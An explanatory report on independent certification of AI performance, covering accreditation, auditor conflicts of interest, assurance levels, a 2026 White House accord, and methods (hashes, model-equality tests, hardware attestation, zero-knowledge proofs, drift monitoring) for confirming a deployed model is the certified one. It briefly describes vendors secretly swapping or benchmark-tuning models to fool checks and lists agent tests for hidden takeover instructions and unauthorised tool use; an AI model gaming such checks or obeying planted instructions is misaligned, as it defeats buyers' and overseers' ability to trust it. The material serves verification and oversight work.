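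Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which they compare their results with those of other laboratories. For AI, an organiser could send the same frozen classifier to several laboratories. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate and each laboratory tests it on 1,000 cases of its own, drawn from the same population. Each result has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, so two sound laboratories should differ by less than about 1.9 points in 95% of comparisons. A larger gap suggests a fault in a laboratory's data or procedure. The organiser could also plant a fault, such as some wrong labels or a few test cases copied from the training data, and see which laboratories find it.

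Accreditation is a weaker check on independence than many buyers probably assume. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to manage threats to its impartiality, but a developer's in-house laboratory can still be accredited. ISO/IEC 17065 is stricter because it bars a certifier from designing the products it certifies or advising clients on them. Neither standard gives the public a right to see a failed test. Laboratories normally treat results as the customer's confidential information, so a developer can withhold a bad report and show buyers only a good one.

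As of 2026, accreditation for AI work is most developed for management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described at the start. Accreditation for measuring performance exists mainly for narrow, well-established tasks. For example, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme covers biometric testing, and the FIDO Alliance accredits laboratories for its own scheme.

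Nothing comparable seems to exist for testing the most capable general-purpose models. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of these models, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties, and others were still asking for one in September.

Private certification schemes are starting to appear. Desai describes one offered jointly by the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for AI agents. The scheme pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents. She points out that a better method still doesn't establish that the people applying it are competent or independent.

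### When the developer chooses and pays

An assessor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, because a client that fails may take its next product to another assessor. The assessor can be lenient without falsifying a result, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the developer's choice of metric, or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on disputed cases.

A developer can also gain by choosing among laboratories' results, even when every laboratory is honest. Suppose a system falls just short of the requirement, and each laboratory's test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. If the developer hires five laboratories and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting a certificate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To prevent this, a certifier can require developers to register each test publicly before it begins.

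Developers of leading models control access as well as payment, which gives them further ways to influence an assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders usually get non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Such terms can also keep a conflict of interest hidden. For example, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that the company had funded FrontierMath.

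### The test of Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technology, an American company, sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. The scanners use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless items such as keys and phones. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanners and produced a public report and a private one.

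IPVM, a trade publication that covers security equipment, obtained the private version and reported that Evolv had been able to edit the public one before publication. The BBC reported in 2022 that, according to the private version, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The public report left out this result. Evolv has defended keeping such details private, arguing that they would help attackers.

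The scanner missed ten times in 24 attempts, a rate of 42%. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 61%. The test was therefore far too small to establish the scanner's error rate, but it gave a school reason to expect that the scanner would often miss a large knife.

In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the FTC, the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was then stabbed with it. The school raised the sensitivity, and the reported false alarm rate at the new setting was 50%. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

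Evolv's concern about attackers is a reasonable ground for withholding which knife got through and how the tester carried it, but a report could still give the number of misses and attempts. If those figures are also too sensitive to publish, the assessor can give them to buyers in confidence. A buyer who sees only a report without them can't use the test to decide whether to buy.

A developer should still be able to correct mistakes in a draft, because assessors sometimes misread settings and mislabel cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving developers structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards to keep them from influencing the conclusions. The assessor could deposit a hash of the results, as described earlier, before the developer sees a draft. The developer would then comment in writing, and the assessor, who alone would edit the report, would publish the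 comments with its answers.

### Assigned assessors, pooled fees, public money and liability

Assessors have a conflict of interest when the developer both chooses and pays them. A neutral body can assign assessors to developers instead. If all developers pay into a common fund that pays assessors a fixed fee, no assessor's pay depends on satisfying a particular client.

The best evidence for this combination comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories ordinarily chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors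 were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI agent's performance. But the incentives were the same as in AI testing, and the size of the effect suggests that professional standards alone do not overcome them.

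Repeat measurements are worth copying in any case, because retesting a random sample would deter careless laboratories as well as medical device makers. The reviewer should investigate only differences larger than sampling error would explain.

Public funding makes an evaluator more financially independent, because the developer pays nothing. NIST's face recognition tests and the work of the UK's AI Security Institute are examples. But budgets may be too small to cover many products, governments can change priorities, and a developer may refuse to take part unless the law requires it.

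Liability doesn't change who chooses and pays the assessor, but an assessor that may have to compensate users has a reason to check more carefully. In 2021 a French appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had been negligent in certifying PIP, a company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. An insurer that certifies the systems it covers also has a reason to check carefully, since it pays when they fail.

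However, courts act years after the harm, and users have to prove that the assessor was careless, which is hard because even a sound test will pass some bad systems by chance. Fear of lawsuits can also lead assessors to write scopes so narrow that their certificates cover almost nothing. Liability works best where a harmful failure is easy to recognise and a published standard specifies what the assessor should have done.

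### A clearinghouse for AI evaluation

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), written by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh and published on 28 September, combines several of these remedies. It proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse with four functions:

1. It would oversee the firms that audit AI.
2. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
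3. It would help fund the field, including new firms, through fees from developers that opt in.
4. It would assign auditors to audits, so that developers could not choose their own.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where buyers do not simply take the maker's word. They go too far in arguing that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developer or by firms it selected. Epoch AI and government institutes choose some of their own tests, and anybody can test a model whose weights are public. The argument is closer to the truth for claims that an outsider can check only with the developer's cooperation.

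One objection is that somebody has to pay for the clearinghouse's staff as well as the tests. A flat fee would be hardest on small developers. Fees in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but a few large companies would then supply most of the money. Testing costs also vary greatly between products, since a test on stored scans is much cheaper than a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

Scarce expertise is probably the harder problem. Random assignment requires several qualified assessors. If only one laboratory in the country can test a runway detector properly, the clearinghouse will assign that laboratory every time. Many people who understand leading models have worked for the companies that build them, or may want to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest but also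 shrink the supply of auditors. They also suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills.

The third objection is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the industry it supervises. Companies that pay the fees, supply the experts and attend every consultation will have more influence than buyers do. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and they want Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors rather than have them do all the testing. But if the government directly oversaw the clearinghouse, partisan influence could capture it too. Publishing every assignment, failed test and repeat measurement would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

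Because the fee is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that dislikes its results can threaten to leave and stop paying. The scheme would work better if large buyers or insurers required participation. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audit requirements into public procurement, which would have this effect without a general legal duty.

A certifier of performance could start without a federal clearinghouse, by registering tests beforehand, publishing failures and repeating a sample of tests. These measures would remove much of the benefit of choosing a lenient laboratory, and they seem enough for a scratch detector. The case for assigned assessors is much stronger for a system whose errors could kill people, or one that only a few laboratories can test.

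### What each kind of access can support

An assessor with limited access can still make a true statement, provided it makes a limited one.

| Access | Claim it can support | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent through an ordinary customer account | The service gave this share of correct answers between two dates | Which weights and settings were running, and whether the developer kept the questions |
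| A research account that also returns the probabilities of words | The same, with some checks for exposure to public test questions | The same |
| A sealed computer that neither side can inspect freely | A particular version reached this score on secret cases | Anything that depends on trusting whoever built or runs the sealed computer |
| The weights and all program files | The exact files listed in the certificate reached this score | Whether the developer sells the same files |
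| Training data and a log of all test runs | The test cases were absent from the data examined, and the reported score was not the best of several logged runs | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal documents and interviews with staff | The company follows certain procedures | How often the system is wrong |

More access isn't always better. If the laboratory testing Detector D has the program files and 3,200 new, secret texts, it doesn't need the training records to measure the error rates, for the reasons Durand and colleagues gave for the runway detector. It needs those records if the developer's claim rests on old public texts. A laboratory that asks for everything also has more secrets to protect, and developers will be slower to agree.

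According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of leading language models use only public information and publicly accessible products. Testers therefore have to send their secret questions to the developer's servers, which is the problem described earlier.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini in 2026 on prompts that Google was not allowed to see. A technical report on the test, led by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined, came out on 27 August. According to that report, a developer could also keep an auditor's prompts private by handing over the model's weights, but developers almost never do this.

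The arrangement let Google conceal agreed parts of its code. It also used hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a record of the software loaded on it. AVERI could then check the signed record without receiving the model, and Google could run the model without receiving the prompts.

The pilot could not verify everything, and AVERI still had to trust Google at certain points. A certificate based on such a test should list those points. The test would still provide better evidence than an ordinary hosted test, because it protects the questions and ties the answers to particular software. It might also let a tester use the same secret cases on several developers' models.

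Other industries use simpler methods. Brundage and colleagues mention showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An assessor should be careful with such summaries, because they can leave out an important record, and whoever controls the summarising model may influence what it omits.

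### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much of it depends on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | How the audit works | What a reader could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information was honest and complete | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
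| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and also examines company-wide risks | The claims also agree with internal evidence, although the company could still have hidden something | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The conclusions depend on few assumptions about the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
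| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | The company did not mislead the auditor on anything that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing safety and security across whole companies. They argue that testing a single model is not enough, because harm can also come from stolen weights, poor management decisions or models that a company uses only internally. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

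A performance certificate should therefore give both an assurance level and a confidence interval, since a weakness in either can mislead a buyer. Suppose an auditor at AAL-4 tests a model on 100 cases and it gets 95 right. The auditor can be sure that nobody swapped the model, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still runs from about 89% to 98%. A test at AAL-1 with 10,000 cases would give a much narrower interval, but the auditor would have only the developer's word for which system was tested.

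Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions are among the proposal's many authors. These organisations all test or audit products and could gain from more demand for such work. However, the proposed rules would also bind them. The proposal calls for a supervisor, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

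### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying leading models are supposed to establish:

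1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

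Under the accord, the company measures its model's capabilities itself, as part of the first layer, and nobody outside the company has to measure the model's performance again. An outside evaluator may decide that repeating some of the company's tests is the best way to assess the controls, but it could also do its job by reading records and interviewing staff. Two companies could therefore both comply even if only one had let an outsider run its model.

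Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It leaves open, for example, whether a company may hire an auditor that helped design its controls. The document has one page of text and one of signatures, so it has little room for such rules. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit may end up defining independence themselves.

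The accord also does not guarantee that buyers will see the results. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Board review is useful because a board can act on a bad report, but a buyer would need at least a public summary.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. The accord leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

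Illinois has already gone further than the accord by making audits a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a law, signed in July, that makes Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers of leading models, starting in 2028.

A law that requires a company to be audited every year does not by itself require anyone to measure its models' scores again. An auditor can establish that a developer followed its safety procedures without remeasuring its models' error rates, as the management certificates described earlier show. A legislature that wanted both could require the auditor to pick a few of the developer's published scores at random each year and repeat those tests on new cases.

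## Checking that the system in use is still the one that was certified

A certificate of performance describes one version of a system on one date, but developers keep changing their systems. They retrain a model on new data, round its weights so that it runs on cheaper computers, or put a different model behind the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. A certificate issued for "GPT-4" in March would have overstated the June version's accuracy on this task.

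Some swaps may be deliberate. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, imagine a vendor that tunes a model to be safe and unbiased, which makes it perform somewhat worse, and publishes the safety results but serves customers the untuned model. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. A vendor might also have the more ordinary motive of saving money, since a smaller model costs less to run and many customers would not notice.

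### Hashes and signatures

A buyer who holds the program files can check them in minutes by computing the hash of each file and comparing it with the one on the certificate. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash, so a match means the files are the certified ones.

A dishonest seller could still alter the hashes printed in the certificate. To prevent this, the certifier signs the certificate with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A device can run both checks itself and refuse to load a model that is not on the signed list, much as phones check their operating systems at startup. The list has to cover everything that identifies the system, including the file with the decision threshold.

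Converting a model to another file format changes its hash even if every answer stays the same, so each monthly update will fail the check until the certifier approves the new hashes.

Hashes are little help with a hosted service. If a customer asks the provider for the hash of the model it is running, the provider can copy the hash from the certificate.

### Comparing a service's answers with the original's

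A customer of a hosted service can at least compare the service's answers with those of the certified version. This is easiest for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. The laboratory that tested Detector D, the hypothetical text detector, saved the detector's numerical score for every text. The laboratory can send 50 of those texts through an ordinary customer account and see whether the scores match. Retraining would almost certainly change some of the scores slightly.

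If the service returns only verdicts, the comparison is much less likely to detect a change. Suppose a new version reverses the verdict on 1% of texts. With 50 texts, the laboratory would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of detecting the change. It would need 299 texts for a 95% chance.

Language models usually answer at random from a range of possible texts, so two different answers don't show that the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference copy of the model, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

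MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k measures how similar two texts are, for example by how much they match position by position. If both sets of answers come from the same model, texts from different sets will be as similar as texts from the same set, so the expression will be close to zero. To set a threshold, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes the expression each time. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, it counts as evidence of a change. This gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

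The test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting alterations such as rounding the weights and adding a watermark, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed detectably from those produced by Meta's own weights.

False alarms accumulate if a customer runs the test regularly. In a year of monthly tests, an unchanged service has a 46% chance of raising at least one. If the customer repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when both tests raise one, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. For an alteration of median difficulty, both tests would raise an alarm in 60% of months, so a lasting change would have a 94% chance of being detected within three months.

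A provider can make detection much harder by swapping the model for only some requests. If a share q of the answers comes from another model, the expected MMD² falls to q² times its value when every answer does. When q is 20%, it is one twenty-fifth as large, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) also found that tests based on text alone are weak against subtle changes and against providers that adapt to the test. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigns to words are stronger, but many services do not return them.

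A significant difference also doesn't show that the service has become worse. As the comparison of inference engines showed, the same weights can give different answers in different software, sometimes with almost the same score. When a certifier finds a significant difference, it should ask the provider what changed and rerun part of the performance test.

### Hardware that signs a record of what ran

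Hardware attestation, which AVERI used in its test of Gemini, works in outline as follows:

1. The chip's maker builds a private key into the processor and publishes the means to check its signatures.
2. When the provider starts the service, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads into a protected area of memory.
3. The loaded software computes the hash of the model's weights and adds it to the record.
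4. A customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't replay an old record.
5. The processor signs the record together with that number, and the customer compares the hashes with those in the certificate.

For a performance test, the record can also include hashes of the test data and the results. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. In one benchmark study of Nvidia's H100 chip, the method slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

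Someone still has to inspect the software behind the hashes, because a program that reports the hash of one model and answers with another would also get a valid signature. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker and the physical security of the machine, which here belongs to the provider, the party the check is meant to catch. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that sign such records on current Intel processors and could forge the evidence.

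Hardware attestation is therefore good evidence that staff who can't tamper with the machines haven't carelessly updated the system or quietly changed it to cut costs. If the provider itself is determined to cheat, attestation is much more convincing when an independent company runs the data centre.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. In South and colleagues' system, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement is that a model whose weights have a given hash produces a given output for a given input. The proof is a zkSNARK, a small file that anyone can check quickly without contacting the provider.

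A small file can cover millions of calculations because they can all be checked together. Software writes the whole model as a long list of equations such as z = w × x + b, each describing one step inside the network. The equations all hold only if the provider carried out every step correctly with the same weights. The software then encodes the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a provider who cheated at even one step would have a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, and checking a single unpredictable point is enough. If d is ten million and there are about 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false polynomial passes the check with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹.

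The procedure has six steps:

1. The provider converts the finished model into a standard file format. A program called ezkl turns it into equations and produces a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The provider publishes the hash of the weights, which commits it to one model.
3. It runs the model on each test case in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs.
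4. For each case, it generates a proof that weights with the published hash produce that output from that input.
5. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the right answers and work out the score.
6. Later, a customer who doubts an answer sends it back with the original input. The provider has to prove that the same weights produce that answer, within a small allowance for rounding. If it can't, it fails the challenge.

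At step 5, the provider can instead combine everything into one proof of overall accuracy. This hides the individual outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation, but it also stops readers from computing the error rate for a particular group of people.

In 2024 the method was practical only for small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
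|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network (multilayer perceptron) | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

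The language model took about 20 times as long as the image generator with only a quarter of the parameters. Proving time depends on the number of equations, not parameters, and the language model needed almost five times as many equations. Each proof also covered only one token, a word or part of a word. At 46 minutes per token, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would have taken one machine 16 days, although several machines can share the work.

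Specialised systems soon handled much larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In 2025 a more general tool, zkPyTorch, took about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For comparison, DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

Because a proof takes much longer to produce than an answer, South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and supply proofs later, either for every answer or only for those that customers challenge. If a provider uses a different model for 10% of its answers and customers challenge 29 answers at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the challenged answers came from the different model.

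However, challenging an answer that came from a different model does not always expose the swap. As South and colleagues acknowledge, a later proof shows that the provider has a model that can produce the answer, not that this model produced it. Suppose the provider replaces a yes-or-no classifier, for every query, with a cheaper one that gives the same verdict in 98% of cases. On average, only one challenge in 50 will expose the swap, so customers need 149 challenges for a 95% chance of catching it. Each challenge is much more likely to catch a swap if the service returns a numerical score, because two models will rarely agree to several decimal places. The provider should also sign each answer when it sends it, so that it cannot later deny having given it.

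### What the proof leaves open

A valid set of proofs establishes that a given model produced the stated outputs, and therefore the stated score, on a given dataset. It does not show whether the data suited the buyer's purpose, whether the developer had already trained on them, or whether the labels were right. South and colleagues give the example of a provider that trains a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serves that same model. The model would pass every check and still be a poor product. A developer could also try 20 models and publish proofs only for the one that scored best.

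If the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights before the tester releases new cases, the developer can't have trained that model on them. The cases can't stay secret because the developer needs them to make the proofs, so the tester needs a new set each time. The tester still has to choose suitable cases and label them correctly.

The proof also covers only what the software turned into equations. The nanoGPT proof started from text already divided into tokens. An AI agent's searches, tools and harness would be outside the proof unless somebody encoded them too. Anyone who kept the random numbers used to create the proof system's public parameters could forge proofs. Projects such as ezkl therefore use parameters to which many people contributed, which are safe if at least one contributor destroyed their share of the random numbers.

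For most certificates in 2026, zero-knowledge proofs seem worthwhile only when a small model makes important decisions and its developer will not let any laboratory hold the weights. Otherwise, a laboratory can run the model files itself and publish their hashes.

### Which changes need a new test

All four checks can detect a change, but someone must then decide whether it matters. This problem is older than machine learning: Anisetti and colleagues describe how certification by testing became difficult when applications began to combine different online services on each run, so certifiers had to monitor the applications and verify them again during use. They argue that a learned model also needs a certificate that tracks its changes.

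For a certificate of performance, a reasonable minimum is:

| Change | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| New file format or computer | Records the new hashes and checks that the saved cases still give the same outputs |
| New threshold for the same model | Recalculates both error rates from the saved scores |
| Rounded weights, new inference engine, reworded prompt or modest retraining | Runs a regression test, which compares the new version with the certified one on the same cases |
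| Different base model, task or population | Runs a full test on new cases |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, gives a longer list of reasons for reassessment in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. AIUC would reassess an agent after changes to its tools, permissions, memory, data sources or safeguards, and after a serious incident. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the developer can show which parts the change doesn't affect.

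That works well for ordinary software around a model, such as a new login page, but it is riskier for the model itself. A sentence added to a prompt to improve answers about refunds may also change answers about deliveries, so a regression test should cover the whole claim.

### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

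The maker of an eye-disease detector might, for example, plan to support a second camera. The plan would specify the number of patients to photograph, the reference standard and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. If the new version fell below that sensitivity, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

This prevents the maker from choosing a convenient pass mark after seeing the result. But the maker normally runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed, so ISO/IEC would call the result a declaration. A certifier could use the same kind of plan and have an independent laboratory do the measuring.

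The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### When the cases change

Drift, a change in the cases a system receives, can lower its performance even if no file has changed. For example, the scratch detector's accuracy will fall from 80% to 50% if customers begin to order as many red parts as blue ones, although its hash stays the same.

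Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped by 43% across 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived in spring 2020, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

The easiest way to detect drift is to monitor the inputs, because this requires no labels. A batch of 1,000 parts at the factory should contain about 200 red ones, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13, so a batch with 250 is a clear warning. The share of cases that raise an alarm is also easy to track, but a rise can mean that the disease has become more common or that the detector has become worse.

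Monitoring inputs will miss a change in which answers are correct, for example if a new language model writes marketing copy that looks just like a person's. To detect such a change, someone has to label a random sample of recent cases. Suppose a system was 97% accurate when certified, and the operator labels 300 cases each quarter and raises an alarm at 15 or more errors. An unchanged system would average nine errors and trigger a false alarm in about 4% of quarters. If accuracy had fallen to 93%, the errors would trigger an alarm in about 93% of quarters.

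Such labels can mislead when people act on the system's output. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents the illness, the alert may be recorded as false.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

An expiry date protects buyers from changes that nobody noticed or reported. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric systems, and five years for AI in regulated products. That is a long time for software that changes every month, so its certificate of performance should probably expire after a year.

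A certifier also needs to act before the expiry date. It can suspend a certificate while it investigates a failed check or a complaint, and withdraw it if the system no longer meets the claim. If the fault affects only some uses, it can narrow the certificate's scope instead.

After a certifier withdraws a certificate, buyers still have the copies they downloaded, and the signatures on those copies remain valid. The certifier therefore has to publish a register of each certificate's current status, and buyers have to check it. AIUC suggests that an assurance record show whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment.

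### AIUC-1 and quarterly tests of AI agents

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has required repeated testing of AI agents since 2025. Outside auditors examine the developer's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the developer needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents.

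The July 2026 version of the standard requires quarterly tests by outsiders of whether the agent:

- resists attacks, such as hidden instructions meant to take it over
- produces harmful output, such as offensive content, deception or risky advice
- strays outside its purpose, for example into politics or medical advice
- produces other output that the developer's own list of risks classes as high-risk
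- makes up facts
- misuses its tools by taking unauthorised actions or reading restricted information

These tests examine the agent's behaviour, so they come much closer to a certificate of performance than a management audit does. But the requirements set neither a minimum number of test cases nor a maximum failure rate, so two agents could both complete their quarterly tests with very different error rates.

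Quarterly testing also leaves gaps, because outsiders may test only one version in three if a developer updates its agent every month. Between tests, the standard relies on the developer to define which changes need approval, test them and name someone to approve them. One example of such a change is a 10% shift in evaluation results. That threshold is far too coarse for a claim of 95% accuracy, because a fall to 90% would double the number of errors without triggering approval. The standard also makes checksums and signed files optional, although they would show exactly which model was running.

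Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He adds that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. But that incentive applies mainly to failures that lead to insurance claims, because the insurer loses no money when a customer gets a wrong answer and never files a claim.

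### A schedule for monthly updates

Suppose the developer of Detector D releases a new version every month. The laboratory has already tested version 4.1 on 1,800 machine-written and 1,400 human-written texts, which are still secret. Version 4.1 missed 144 of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 11 of the human ones, so it passed. Collecting new texts is expensive, but running the old ones again costs almost nothing. The laboratory could work to this schedule:

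| When | Check | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Record the new hashes and run the 3,200 old texts | The new version stays off the certificate until it passes a full retest |
| Every quarter | Label 300 recent customer texts, and send some saved texts through a customer account | The laboratory investigates, and suspends the certificate if the cause could affect the claim |
| After a trigger | Full retest on 3,200 new texts | The new version gets no certificate, and the laboratory publishes the failure |
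| Every 12 months | Full retest on 3,200 new texts, even without a trigger | The certificate expires |

The monthly test can detect small changes in performance because both versions are tested on the same texts. Suppose a harmless update changes the verdict on 36 machine-written texts, and each change is equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. The difference in misses between the two versions then has a standard deviation of √36, or 6. With a new sample of texts for each version, the standard deviation would be about 16.

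The laboratory could call for a full retest if the new version misses at least 156 machine-written texts (12 more than version 4.1) or flags at least 17 human-written ones (six more). If a harmless update also changes the verdict on about six human texts, it has roughly a 4% chance of triggering a retest, so the developer would face an unnecessary retest about every two years. An update that lowered the detection rate by one percentage point would trigger a retest about 80% of the time, and one that raised the false-positive rate by one point would do so about 97% of the time.

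The laboratory should always compare a new version with version 4.1, not with the previous month's. Otherwise the system could lose half a point each month, pass every comparison and be almost six points worse by the end of the year. The laboratory should also report only pass or fail, so that the old texts stay useful for longer.

The contract should specify from the start what else triggers a full retest. Triggers could include a new base model, a request to cover other kinds of text, an alarm in the quarterly sample, or the arrival of a popular language model that is not among the five in the claim. The number of retests also needs a limit, because a detector that falls just short of the claim would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly attempts by luck.

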